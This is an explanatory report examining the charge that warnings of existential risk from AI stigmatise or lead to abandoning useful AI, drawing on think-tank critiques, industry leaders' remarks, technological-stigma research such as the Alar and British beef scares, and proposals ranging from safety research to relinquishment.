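# Does concern about existential risk from AI stigmatise or abandon beneficial technology?

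## The charge, its history and its four steps

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of it in growing numbers since the mid-2010s. Critics reply that talk of extinction frightens the public, investors and lawmakers away from AI as a whole, so that people unfairly stigmatise or even abandon a useful technology. This complaint, which this report calls "the charge", is more than ten years old.

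### What the warnings are about

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher known for his work on existential risk, explained the idea to the online magazine UnHerd in November 2023. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Extinction is the obvious case. Another is a very bad state of affairs that nobody can ever escape, such as a worldwide surveillance dictatorship too strong to overthrow. A collapse of civilisation would not necessarily count, since another civilisation might arise hundreds or thousands of years later.

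The technical worry about AI is the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable system do what its builders intend. Bostrom argues that a method of steering may work on today's systems and then fail on one more intelligent than the people overseeing it, when they can no longer follow what it is doing or why. The builders might have to get it right on the first try. Other routes to disaster include people using AI to make biological weapons and governments using it to entrench themselves.

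The best-known version of the warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, at the top, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up the discussion. The statement proposes no policy and doesn't specify which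 kinds of AI it means, though the term covers a program that reads X-rays as well as a machine nobody has built yet.

In June 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for faster innovation, listed the losses that critics usually cite. It expected slower AI development to mean lower growth in incomes per head, slower progress in health care and the environment, and less improvement in a wide range of goods and services (ITIF, 2016). Some of the gains at stake come from narrow tools, AI systems that do one task, such as reading mammograms. Others come from general-purpose models, which do many kinds of task and which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The warnings about existential risk don't concern tools like mammogram readers. They concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability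 at the time, and above all their successors. But a frontier model that could help to find a drug could also be the kind of system people fear, so beneficial AI and dangerous AI are not always separate products.

### The Luddite Award

ITIF also gave an annual award for bad anti-technology ideas, the Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominees, including "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, campaigners against genetically modified food and states that had banned red light cameras. The "alarmists" won with 27 per cent of a month-long public vote, and ITIF (2016) announced the result on 19 January.

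Robert Atkinson, then ITIF's president, objected to the effect of the group's words. Doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public", he said, and so would probably erode support for research, development and adoption. He did not think Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, the two most famous people in the group, were personally Luddites, and he granted that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. By July of that year, ITIF (2016) was warning of a "tipping point" after which policymakers might decide to slow the field down.

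Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied to the nominations on 24 December 2015, before the award was made. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had raised the same worry, and argued that "Luddite" has lost its meaning if it applies to Turing and Musk. They wrote that their goal was to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial. They also argued that a lack of safety research could itself slow the field, because a localised failure of control, such as the stock market "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence.

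They then pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever before in the two years since the debate intensified, including a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI, much of it from Musk.

That is a good answer to anyone who predicted a collapse in funding. It is a weaker answer to Atkinson, who said only that panic "could" hold investment back, because total investment can rise and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. The OpenAI example is stronger evidence than the total, since fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason it was funded. If warnings can attract money as well as deter it, their net effect on investment is unknown until somebody measures it.

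ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, subtitled "Not all innovation is good", raised a different objection to the award. On that view, opposing a particular technology is not wrong in itself, and one has to ask whether the opposition was right.

### The causal chain

Atkinson gave the charge its clearest form four years later. The Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter urging European Union policymakers not to weaken AI regulation. Atkinson (2020), in *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls*, called the signatories opponents of AI who posed as its friends. He wrote that giving credence to their fears limits public support for the technology, discourages investment in AI research, development and adoption, and slows innovation.

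In 2020, Atkinson supported the claim about investment, the middle of the chain, by linking to ITIF's own 2016 press release announcing the Luddite Award. In that press release, ITIF only predicted the loss of investment.

Atkinson also wrote that governments should clear the way for innovation when it benefits society and poses "modest and not irreversible risks". Extinction is irreversible, so someone who warns of it could accept this principle in full and still reject his conclusion, disagreeing only about whether the risk is real. Atkinson thought it was not. His reason, which has aged badly, was that the AI systems of the day were only finding statistical correlations and had very little chance of becoming "intelligent" in the foreseeable future.

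ITIF responded to the extinction statement within about two weeks. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella objected that the one-sentence statement did not mention AI's benefits, only "extinction" and two frightening comparisons that were certain to "trouble the public". He rejected both comparisons, arguing that a virus is something to contain while AI is a tool people want, and that nuclear weapons are military while AI mostly is not. He thought climate change would have been a better analogy because fossil fuels are everywhere and very useful, their harm builds up over time, and decades of warnings have produced gradual adjustment.

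Moschella is right that the sentence leaves out the benefits, but we would need surveys to tell whether it troubled the public. His climate comparison shows that the two sides disagree about whether there will be time to adjust. If harm from AI accumulates slowly, patience is sensible, and so is his advice to start from existing law and regulate specific problems as they appear. But if Bostrom is right that there may be only one try, gradual adjustment will not be possible.

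### Bostrom's own worry

In the same UnHerd interview, Bostrom became the critics' first example of a leading figure on existential risk who feared that the alarm might go too far. Over the previous year or so, he had begun to worry about a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. AI might become "so stigmatised that it just becomes impossible for anybody to say anything positive", which could lead to a permanent ban. He thought this would be tragic, and called it unlikely, but less unlikely than a year earlier.

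Part of Bostrom's reasoning concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose advanced synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent AI could each kill everyone. If they arrive in that order, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, it could handle the other two. Assuming, for illustration, a one-in-ten chance of extinction at each stage, the probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, on the first path and 90 per cent on the second. Bostrom added that the real choice is more complicated, since people also need time to prepare for AI. The argument makes stigma a possible source of existential risk, as well as something that holds back living standards.

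Critics drew attention to these remarks. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented them as a reversal and quoted Bostrom comparing the panic to "a big wrecking ball", a phrase that does not appear in UnHerd's published transcript. Further down, the article did report that he still thought concern about AI was too low, which is inconsistent with a reversal. Bostrom wanted concern to rise slightly from its November 2023 level and then stop rising. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a reply to one such critic, reprints the whole passage.

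### "Technopanic"

In May 2024 the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation group, published the longest statement of the charge, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) adopted the term "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accepted that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly, but they objected to the use of fear as a tactic. They argued that framing AI in extremely negative terms can lead policymakers to adopt rules that would "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". They also blamed the press, citing a Guardian editor who had said that his piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

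They also had a fair point that at least some of the people issuing warnings had changed their position. In 2015 Tegmark denied any wish to slow AI research. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and calling for a government moratorium if they refused.

The evidence that fear of extinction has led lawmakers to restrict beneficial technology is weak. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues counted over 90 AI-related bills by the summer of 2023 and nearly 600 in the American states by April 2024, but the motives they described were mostly ordinary. Italy suspended ChatGPT for a month over privacy. Senator Josh Hawley wanted to protect children and keep the technology from foreign adversaries. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues conceded that such measures address risks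 "more mundane" than superintelligence. Where fear of extinction did motivate a proposal, as in a report for the State Department that recommended outlawing models above a certain level of computing power, the proposal was aimed at frontier models and would not have affected software that reads mammograms.

Their polling predates the famous letters. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and the share who did rose from 44 to 56 per cent. Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter and more than three months before the extinction statement, so neither can have caused the rise. Earlier warnings or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might have.

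### The charge in 2026

By 2026 the charge had spread from think tanks to industry leaders. In February, City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) argued that wrong predictions of disaster were making it hard to advance important technology. The most prominent critic has been Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

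Huang said on the No Priors podcast in January that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with an end-of-the-world narrative. According to TechSpot, he said that when 90 per cent of the messaging is pessimistic, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". He gave no source for the 90 per cent. Atkinson had worried about lost growth, whereas Huang claims that fear reduces investment in the work that would make AI less dangerous. If true, this should trouble the people issuing the warnings most.

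In the spring Huang used a different example. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their warnings backfire. If they persuade graduates not to become software engineers, and the country then needs more software engineers than ever, he said, "that's hurtful". His claim was conditional and concerned predictions about jobs, which he conflated with predictions of extinction. He also said it was important to advocate guard rails.

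Huang's remarks in September were harsher. They came after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reported that Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and preferred existing laws to new AI regulation. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reported that he called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public and suspected them of "ulterior reasons". Two days after those reports, he told a conference in San Francisco that such predictions "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). The harm he described in September was to a frightened public, whereas his claim about lost investment dates from January.

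Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made the most selective version of the charge in a March letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He described an "anti-AI coalition" looking for arguments to slow progress, but he exempted people who honestly fear human extinction, writing: "I respect their intellectual honesty, even if I deeply disagree with their position." He objected to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that spread those messages. He feared that AI would be held back as nuclear power was, and he backed a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

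Ng's letter fits the charge less well than its title suggests. He cited message tests by a British group in which the extinction argument largely failed, while arguments about warfare, the environment, jobs and harm to children worked better. If he is right, public fear of AI may be growing and doing harm mainly for reasons other than existential warnings.

### Who gains

Each side accuses the other of self-interest, and both have some grounds. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* noted in September that Huang can sell more chips if AI grows more and meets fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor Axios consulted, thought Huang was both "talking his own book" and a genuine techno-optimist. Ng's company teaches people to build with AI.

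On the other side, three of the signatories of the extinction statement run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that calling a product dangerously powerful advertises it, and Ng accuses big AI companies of stressing danger in order to block free open-source rivals. Some nonprofits also have a stake, since they depend on grants for work on this risk. Hinton, Bengio and Russell fit the pattern less well, since they signed as university professors. People's positions also shift when they change jobs, perhaps because of it. Mustafa Suleyman signed in 2023 as head of the start-up Inflection. By November 2025 he was running Microsoft's AI group and calling public criticism of AI "mind-blowing".

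The critics' case contains a tension, although this does not settle whether the warnings are true or harmful. In January Huang said that doom talk scares investment away. In September, speaking about cybersecurity fears at a Goldman Sachs conference, he asked what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem". The two claims are compatible only if different people react differently to fear. Axios (2026) suggested in March that presenting AI as so powerful that only a few companies can build it safely is effective with funders but frightens consumers. If so, the damage should appear in public acceptance and perhaps in law, and much less in funding for frontier laboratories.

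### The four steps

Stripped of its quarrels over motive, the charge is an argument in four steps:

1. Warnings about existential risk raise fear of AI.
2. The fear spreads to useful tools that do not carry the risk.
3. People then use those tools less, investors fund them less, or governments permit them less.
4. The benefits lost outweigh the risk removed.

The full charge needs all four. Atkinson's chain covers the first and third and takes the second for granted, as most versions do.

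The best evidence on step 1 comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. The step holds if people who read an extinction warning are more afraid of AI afterwards than people who read something neutral, and still are weeks later. No difference, or one that fades in days, would count against it. Polls showing that fear of AI has risen over time prove little either way, for the reason the Monmouth figures illustrate.

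Step 2 is spillover, the spread of fear or restriction from the systems a warning concerns to others that do not carry the risk. It would gain support if people who had read about rogue superintelligence became less willing to let software check their medical scans, or if the definitions in a law written for frontier models also covered hospital tools. It would fail if public fear and legal restrictions stayed confined to the systems that carry the risk. General-purpose models make this step hard to judge, because caution about a frontier model that does carry the risk is not spillover, even when the same model is useful.

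The evidence for step 3 has to come from behaviour, such as usage, investment, approvals and bans. Rising totals rule out wholesale abandonment, but they could still be lower than they would have been without the warnings. To show such a loss, critics would need a comparison, for example between countries or kinds of tool with more and less exposure to the warnings. They would also need some evidence that existential fear was the cause, so a ban over privacy would not count. Step 3 can also happen without the first two steps, if a few officials read an open letter and act on it while the public pays no attention.

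Step 4 weighs the benefits lost against how much the warnings lower the chance of catastrophe. Both have to be estimated, and no experiment will settle the comparison. The result also depends heavily on how much danger a critic accepts at the start. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates denial, which dismisses the danger, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. For Huang, who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, step 4 follows at once, because warnings that reduce no risk cannot justify any loss. A critic who accepts even a small chance has to find the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the loss, and then argue that the warnings achieve less than that.

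## What it means to stigmatise a technology

Critics of warnings about existential risk from AI often use "stigmatise" for any bad publicity. Bostrom used it more strongly, to mean that nobody can say anything positive about AI. Researchers who study stigma define stigma more exactly, and their definition helps distinguish an unfair reaction to AI from an ordinary warning about it.

### From branded people to tainted products

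The ancient Greeks used the word stigma for signs cut or burnt into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that other people would avoid them, especially in public places. By 1963, when the sociologist Erving Goffman published *Stigma*, people used the word more for the disgrace than for the physical mark. Goffman applied it to an attribute that reduces its bearer, in other people's minds, from a whole person to "a tainted, discounted one". The attribute has to clash with what people expect of its bearer. Goffman noted that in some American jobs people without a college degree hide the fact, while in others the few graduates hide their degrees.

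People also assume that someone with one flaw has others. Goffman cites an account of sighted people who shout at the blind as if they were deaf. Some kinds of stigma, such as those of race, nation and religion, apply to every member of a family.

Risk researchers later extended the idea of stigma to things. In 1995 Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic published "Technological Stigma" in *American Scientist*. Technological stigma occurs when a technology is marked as tainted, so that people shun it more than its measured danger explains. *Risk, Media, and Stigma at Rocky Flats* (Flynn, Peters and colleagues, 1998) used the term for people avoiding areas near nuclear facilities, which lowers property values there.

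*The Affect Heuristic*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Rajeev Gowda and Jeffrey Fox, argues that people shun a stigmatised thing partly because it "overturns or destroys a positive condition", so that something that was good, or ought to have been, now seems spoiled. Danger alone is not enough to create a stigma. People know that a chainsaw can injure its user, and they still buy chainsaws. Food is an obvious example of something that can be stigmatised, since people expect it to nourish them. Medical AI is open to the same reaction because its purpose is to do good.

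Slovic's research group measured stigma by asking people what came to mind when they heard the name of a city, having them rate each image from −2 to 2, and adding up the ratings. One respondent's ratings came to 10 for San Diego, with images such as "good beaches" and "zoo", and −9 for Los Angeles, with "smoggy" and "drug place". *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997), then a conference draft, reported that these totals predicted where people said they would like to live, work and go on holiday and, in one study, where they actually went on holiday over the next 18 months. A nuclear waste store brought to mind "death" and "pollution", and people who had nuclear images of Nevada were much less keen to holiday there. Researchers could run the same exercise with "AI scan reading" to see whether people think of killer robots.

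### How a scare grows

In the late 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination, and ordered it burned. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 per cent, which hurt every producer.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why a hazard that experts consider minor can have such large effects. Social amplification of risk is their name for the process by which media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink the public response to a hazard. They took the idea from communications theory, in which each relay receives a signal, alters it and sends on a new one. In outline, the process runs like this:

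1. Something happens, such as an accident, or somebody reports a danger.
2. "Stations" pick up the signal. These include scientists, public agencies, journalists, activist groups and friends. Each of them ignores most of the incoming information, strengthens or weakens the rest, and passes on a new message.
3. The people who receive it interpret it with mental short cuts, judge it by their values and check it against what their peers think.
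4. They decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it, for example by no longer buying a product or by demanding a law.
5. Their actions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, tighter regulation, dearer insurance and lasting distrust. Other people react to those effects in turn, and the consequences spread from one company to its industry and sometimes to other technologies.

Kasperson and colleagues expected a scare to grow with the volume of information, how much it is disputed, how dramatic it is and the images it calls up. Heavy coverage can have a large effect even when the direct harm is small. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, newspapers and magazines ran more than 125,000 stories, and the damage to the painkiller's image cost Johnson & Johnson over a billion dollars.

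Kasperson and colleagues thought that when experts argue about a hazard, the public becomes less sure that anyone understands it, which tends to increase concern about a risk people already fear. If they were right, a public rebuttal of AI warnings, such as Jensen Huang's, may add to the fear it is meant to calm.

They also argued that people react to an event partly as a sign of what may come. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause far more wider alarm than a train wreck that kills many people, because everyone understands trains, while the laboratory accident suggests that worse is on the way. They also expected people to be alarmed when an official resigns "in conscience", because it suggests that managers are hiding a danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was an event of this kind.

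The same process can also lead people to respond too little to a risk. Kasperson and colleagues gave radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers that the public worried about too little. So an amplified response isn't necessarily mistaken. They even saw amplification as a corrective, because it makes people count costs that technical risk assessments leave out, such as lost trust in institutions.

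They went further and denied that there is a "true" risk, as opposed to a "distorted" one. Taken literally, that would make it impossible to call any public reaction excessive. But they had set out to explain reactions to risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so in practice they too measured the reaction against an expert estimate. Such an estimate exists for apples or cheese, but experts on AI disagree about what the estimate should be.

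The people who proposed the framework called it "fledgling", and it doesn't predict which scares will grow. Flynn and colleagues applied it to Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, using newspaper coverage and a survey of residents for the six years after an FBI raid in 1989. They found it a reasonable framework for understanding what had happened. This is modest support, since it is much easier to fit a framework to events afterwards than to forecast them.

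### Apples and beef

In the spring of 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical apple growers used to regulate growth, could cause cancer. Millions of Americans stopped buying apples and apple products. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994) reported in *Stigma Happens* that the wholesale price fell by about a third between 1989 and 1990. Nationwide revenue dropped by more than $100 million, roughly a tenth of the 1989 figure.

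The evidence against Alar came from animal studies. In *Coping with Stigma*, the published version of their draft, Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) called those studies suspect because the doses were large enough to be acutely toxic. They also noted that no study of human populations had shown Alar to cause cancer. They suspected that CBS only wanted to push the Environmental Protection Agency to act against Alar and did not foresee what would happen to the growers. Growers in Washington State sued CBS, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

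Alar may have been harmful. Its manufacturer withdrew it from food crops later in 1989, and the agency continued to class one of its breakdown products as a probable human carcinogen. The case that the reaction was unfair is stronger for apples than for Alar, because when the national price falls by a third, growers who never sprayed Alar lose money too.

The case of British beef began similarly. After a run of press reports in the autumn of 1995 that eating beef might lead to a fatal brain disease, British beef consumption fell by 20 per cent by Christmas. About 1.4 million households stopped buying beef and thousands of schools took it off the menu. A dozen young people had died of an illness that resembled both bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", and its human counterpart, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). Farmers had to destroy hundreds of thousands of cattle,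 and beef consumption fell in other countries too.

Kunreuther and Slovic would not say whether the response to British beef was an overreaction. They wrote that it might be "a public health miracle" if it had prevented an epidemic, but that it was "wildly exaggerated and destructive" if the beef carried little or no danger. In 1999 they considered the science inconclusive, as they had in the 1997 draft.

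In March 1996 the British government told Parliament that ten young people had probably caught a new form of CJD through exposure to BSE, and later research confirmed the link. The disease, variant CJD, has killed about 180 people in Britain, far fewer than the many thousands some scientists had feared. The truth therefore lay between the two possibilities that Kunreuther and Slovic described, though it was nearer to the first on what mattered most to shoppers, whether beef could kill them. Most victims had probably eaten infected meat years before the scare, so people who gave up beef at the end of 1995 avoided less danger than they may have thought.

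A family that stopped buying beef that December went beyond the established evidence. Within four months the government conceded that such a fear was well founded. A response can look like stigma at the time and later turn out to be largely justified.

It will be harder to judge warnings about AI in hindsight. Doctors could count deaths from variant CJD and compare them with the forecasts. If the warnings about extinction are right and people ignore them, nobody will survive to make that comparison. If no catastrophe comes, critics will say there was never any danger, and those who gave the warnings will say precautions worked.

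### A test with four parts

*The Affect Heuristic* supplies the idea of taint, and Flynn and colleagues supply the link to avoidance. *The Stigma Turbine*, a paper about stigma in markets, defines the thing as "labeling, stereotyping, and devaluation", and its subject includes products and services as well as people. Together with the apple and beef cases, these suggest four conditions for saying that a warning has led people to stigmatise a technology unfairly:

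1. Negative mark. People see the technology as spoiled or tainted, and do not merely think that it carries some risk.
2. Spillover. The mark spreads to members of the same class that do not carry the danger.
3. Avoidance. People refuse the technology, stop buying it, stop funding it or ban it. Telling a pollster that they are worried is not enough.
4. Disproportion. The response is larger than the danger justifies on the best evidence available, and later evidence may change the verdict.

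The charge of stigma holds only if all four conditions are met. Kunreuther and Slovic use the word more broadly, and say that a restaurant with lax hygiene deserves its stigma because losing customers punishes it and deters other restaurants. That restaurant meets two of the conditions, since it has a negative mark and customers avoid it. It fails the other two, because the restaurant next door doesn't suffer and the response is proportionate to the danger. The apples meet all four conditions. British beef met the first three and, in hindsight, only partly met the fourth.

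Stigma can spread far beyond the original hazard. After radioactive caesium contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, hotels elsewhere in the country turned away people from the city. People threw stones at cars from the region, and airline pilots refused to fly with residents of Goiânia aboard. Residents faced this treatment whether or not they had been near the caesium.

Avoidance is the condition that researchers have argued about most. A researcher named Metz held that people's stated fear of nuclear sites was hardly reflected in where they chose to live. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory replied that people are not always free to act on their preferences, since millions live in polluted, crime-ridden cities without liking pollution or crime. They added that growth in Las Vegas did not prove that plans for a nuclear waste store nearby had done no harm, because nobody had worked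 out how the city would have grown without the plans. Their logic is sound, but it could be used indefinitely to excuse a complete lack of evidence, so anyone who alleges avoidance still needs evidence of it.

The conditions also help distinguish stigma from warnings and recalls, which people confuse with it. A warning is a claim that a danger exists. It may be true or false, and it may start a stigma or have no effect. A recall removes particular items because of a particular fault. In the Vacherin case, the recall covered 200 tons of cheese, while the stigma was the fall in sales of cheese outside the recall.

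Criticism should end when the fault is fixed, but stigma can persist. A critic who complains that a program misreads scans of dark-skinned patients should be satisfied once its makers correct the problem. Goffman observed, however, that a person who has a blemish repaired often fails to gain fully normal status, and becomes "someone with a record of having corrected a particular blemish".

### Three hard cases

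The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction is mainly a warning, and it only partly marks AI as bad. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war evokes some of the worst images people have, but calling a risk a priority does not condemn the technology, and several of the signatories build and sell it. Spillover from one kind of AI to another is possible because the statement does not specify which kinds it means. The signatories did not ask anyone to avoid anything. Judging whether the warning is disproportionate requires an estimate of how likely extinction is.

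The statement did have an advantage in amplifying concern about AI risk. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that people notice and believe a message from a group of Nobel laureates in a way that they do not with an industry press release. Turing Award winners and the heads of the leading laboratories have similar standing.

Imagine a patient who refuses to let software analyse her mammogram because she has read that a superintelligent machine may kill everyone. Her refusal meets all four conditions. She sees the program as part of something sinister, she has extended her fear of future systems to a narrow tool, and she has acted on that fear. Her response is also out of proportion, since a program that looks for tumours cannot cause the catastrophe she fears and refusing it does nothing to prevent one.

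The patient's reasons for refusing matter, though. If she thinks the software will miss a tumour, or doesn't want a company to keep her scans, she is judging the tool itself, and warnings about extinction have nothing to do with it. The case is harder if the hospital's scan reader runs on a general-purpose model from a frontier laboratory and she refuses because she doesn't want to give that laboratory money. She is then boycotting the laboratory, and although she may be wrong about how much this achieves, the tool is connected to the thing she fears. One such patient still wouldn't amount to a stigma on medical AI, because a stigma in Goffman's sense depends on a stereotype that many people share.

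In the last case, somebody wants the stigma. In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that a moral backlash could slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. He thought researchers would leave a field that made them outcasts, investors would pull out, and suppliers would drop AI companies for fear of being stigmatised too. He took no position in the essay itself on whether this would be good.

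Miller later argued in a forum post, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, that people who warn of extinction should be willing to call those who build AGI evil and to ostracise them. His main reason was that the public will assume people who warn of extinction but condemn nobody don't believe their own warnings, because a parent who sees somebody threatening a child denounces that person. He also said that years of polite discussion with the companies had failed, and that employees who leave and blow the whistle should be accepted again.

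Miller's plea meets the first condition by design, although the mark falls more on people, as it did in Greece, than on a product. The evidence on spillover is mixed. He has said elsewhere that he doesn't object to narrow tools such as self-driving cars. But his targets include investors, lobbyists, people who defend the industry on social media, and employees who work on safety inside the companies, whose work he dismisses as "performative safety-washing". An OpenAI researcher replied that taking the risk very seriously was the reason for working on alignment there. The two disagree about whether such employees are harmless.

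The backlash that Miller described in 2023 also poses a practical difficulty, because the stigma spreads from a laboratory to anyone who does business with it. That includes hospitals that buy its software, and it is hard to see what would stop the stigma before it reached them.

The plea calls for avoidance, but it is not evidence that any has occurred. Whether the plea is proportionate depends on the size of the danger. Social disgrace is a mild penalty for working on AGI if that work has a serious chance of killing everyone, but any penalty is too much if the chance is zero, as Huang estimates.

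### Whether a few advocates speak for the field

People who warn about AI can reply that Miller does not speak for them. For example, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the extinction statement, but they can hardly share Miller's aim, since he accuses all three by name of "buying people's souls".

The responses to the plea supported it only partly. One respondent wanted to condemn the work and the companies' goals but not most of the individuals, because calling people evil ends conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Another distinguished people who have done evil from people who are evil. The OpenAI researcher doubted that the tactic would work and argued that radicals often set back their own causes.

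Yet several people who objected to Miller's language accepted much of his case. The respondent who would not call most employees evil supported a moral stigma on working at AI companies and had joined protests outside them. Another rejected the rhetoric but agreed that most people at the big AI companies were morally responsible for contributing to an atrocity. Forum threads attract people with strong views, however, so this one cannot show how common support for such a stigma is among people who worry about extinction.

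The reply is also about what most people in the field intend, while the charge is about effects. Kunreuther and Slovic argued in their 1997 draft that a product, place or industry can be stigmatised even when only one expert out of many thinks it dangerous, because people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. Their example was Oxnard, California, a candidate site for a liquefied natural gas terminal in the 1970s. Opponents publicised a consultant's maps of worst-case explosions, each with a different wind direction and none with probabilities. Every resident could find a map on which the vapour cloud covered their own house. Federal regulators estimated the chance of one scenario, in which 130,000 people died, at one in a number with more than fifty zeros. The state legislature passed a siting law that ruled Oxnard out.

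The parallel with AI is imperfect because no regulator has a comparable calculation showing that extinction is that improbable. But Oxnard shows that a small group with a frightening picture can change the law against most expert opinion. Most people who warn about AI do not want to stigmatise it, which is a fair defence of their motives but does not settle how the public has taken their warnings.

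## What it means to abandon a technology, and what those who warn propose

To abandon a technology is to give it up, or to give up a whole class of it, for good. People can stigmatise a technology and still use it, or give one up without any stigma because something better has come along. Critics use "abandon" loosely for anything from a short pause to a worldwide ban, but these differ greatly in how much people lose and whether the restriction ever ends.

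### Five responses to a dangerous technology

The responses below run from the least costly to the most.

| Response | What society gives up | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research alongside development | Only the money and talent that go into safety | Nothing needs to, because development never stops |
| Conditions on release | Products that fail a test or lack a licence | Passing the test |
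| Pause | Further development, for a fixed time or until developers finish a set task | The date, or the end of the task |
| Ban on one class | Every system in the class, while others carry on | A stated condition, or a change in the law |
| Abandonment of the whole technology | All of it, including the safe uses | Nothing, because nobody means to return to it |

A ban on one class can be permanent too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, and refrigeration continued because manufacturers switched to other coolants.

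With any ban, it matters how wide a class of technology it covers and what would end it. A ban works like a long pause if people could realistically meet the condition for lifting it, but amounts to abandonment if nobody ever could.

### Joy's relinquishment and Bostrom's alternative

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a proposal near the bottom of the table in an essay for Wired (2000). He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might each produce things that copy themselves, such as an engineered plague or robots that replace their makers. He thought defences against them would be at least as dangerous as the threats, so the only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

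Joy named no condition for starting again. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, and he hoped that treaties of that kind would lead to "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", which is what critics fear.

Yet Joy didn't want to give up everything. He thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to contain vitamin A, was "probably a good thing" if its developers took proper care. He didn't explain how to give up the knowledge behind an engineered plague while keeping the knowledge behind the rice. He also conceded that a ban would be hard to police because the three technologies he warned about "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", unlike nuclear technology, which more or less had. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, replying in *Promise and Peril* (2000), thought the developments were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines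 and oversight.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) suggested a less drastic approach, differential technological development, in which society slows down dangerous technologies and speeds up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference guide for effective altruists, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

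The idea fits on more than one row of the table, because a government could follow it by paying for safety research, or by banning one kind of AI and subsidising a safer kind. It also leaves open which technologies count as dangerous. Bostrom argued to UnHerd that superintelligent AI might protect humanity from engineered pandemics if it came first and went well. By that argument, AI would belong with both the dangerous and the protective technologies.

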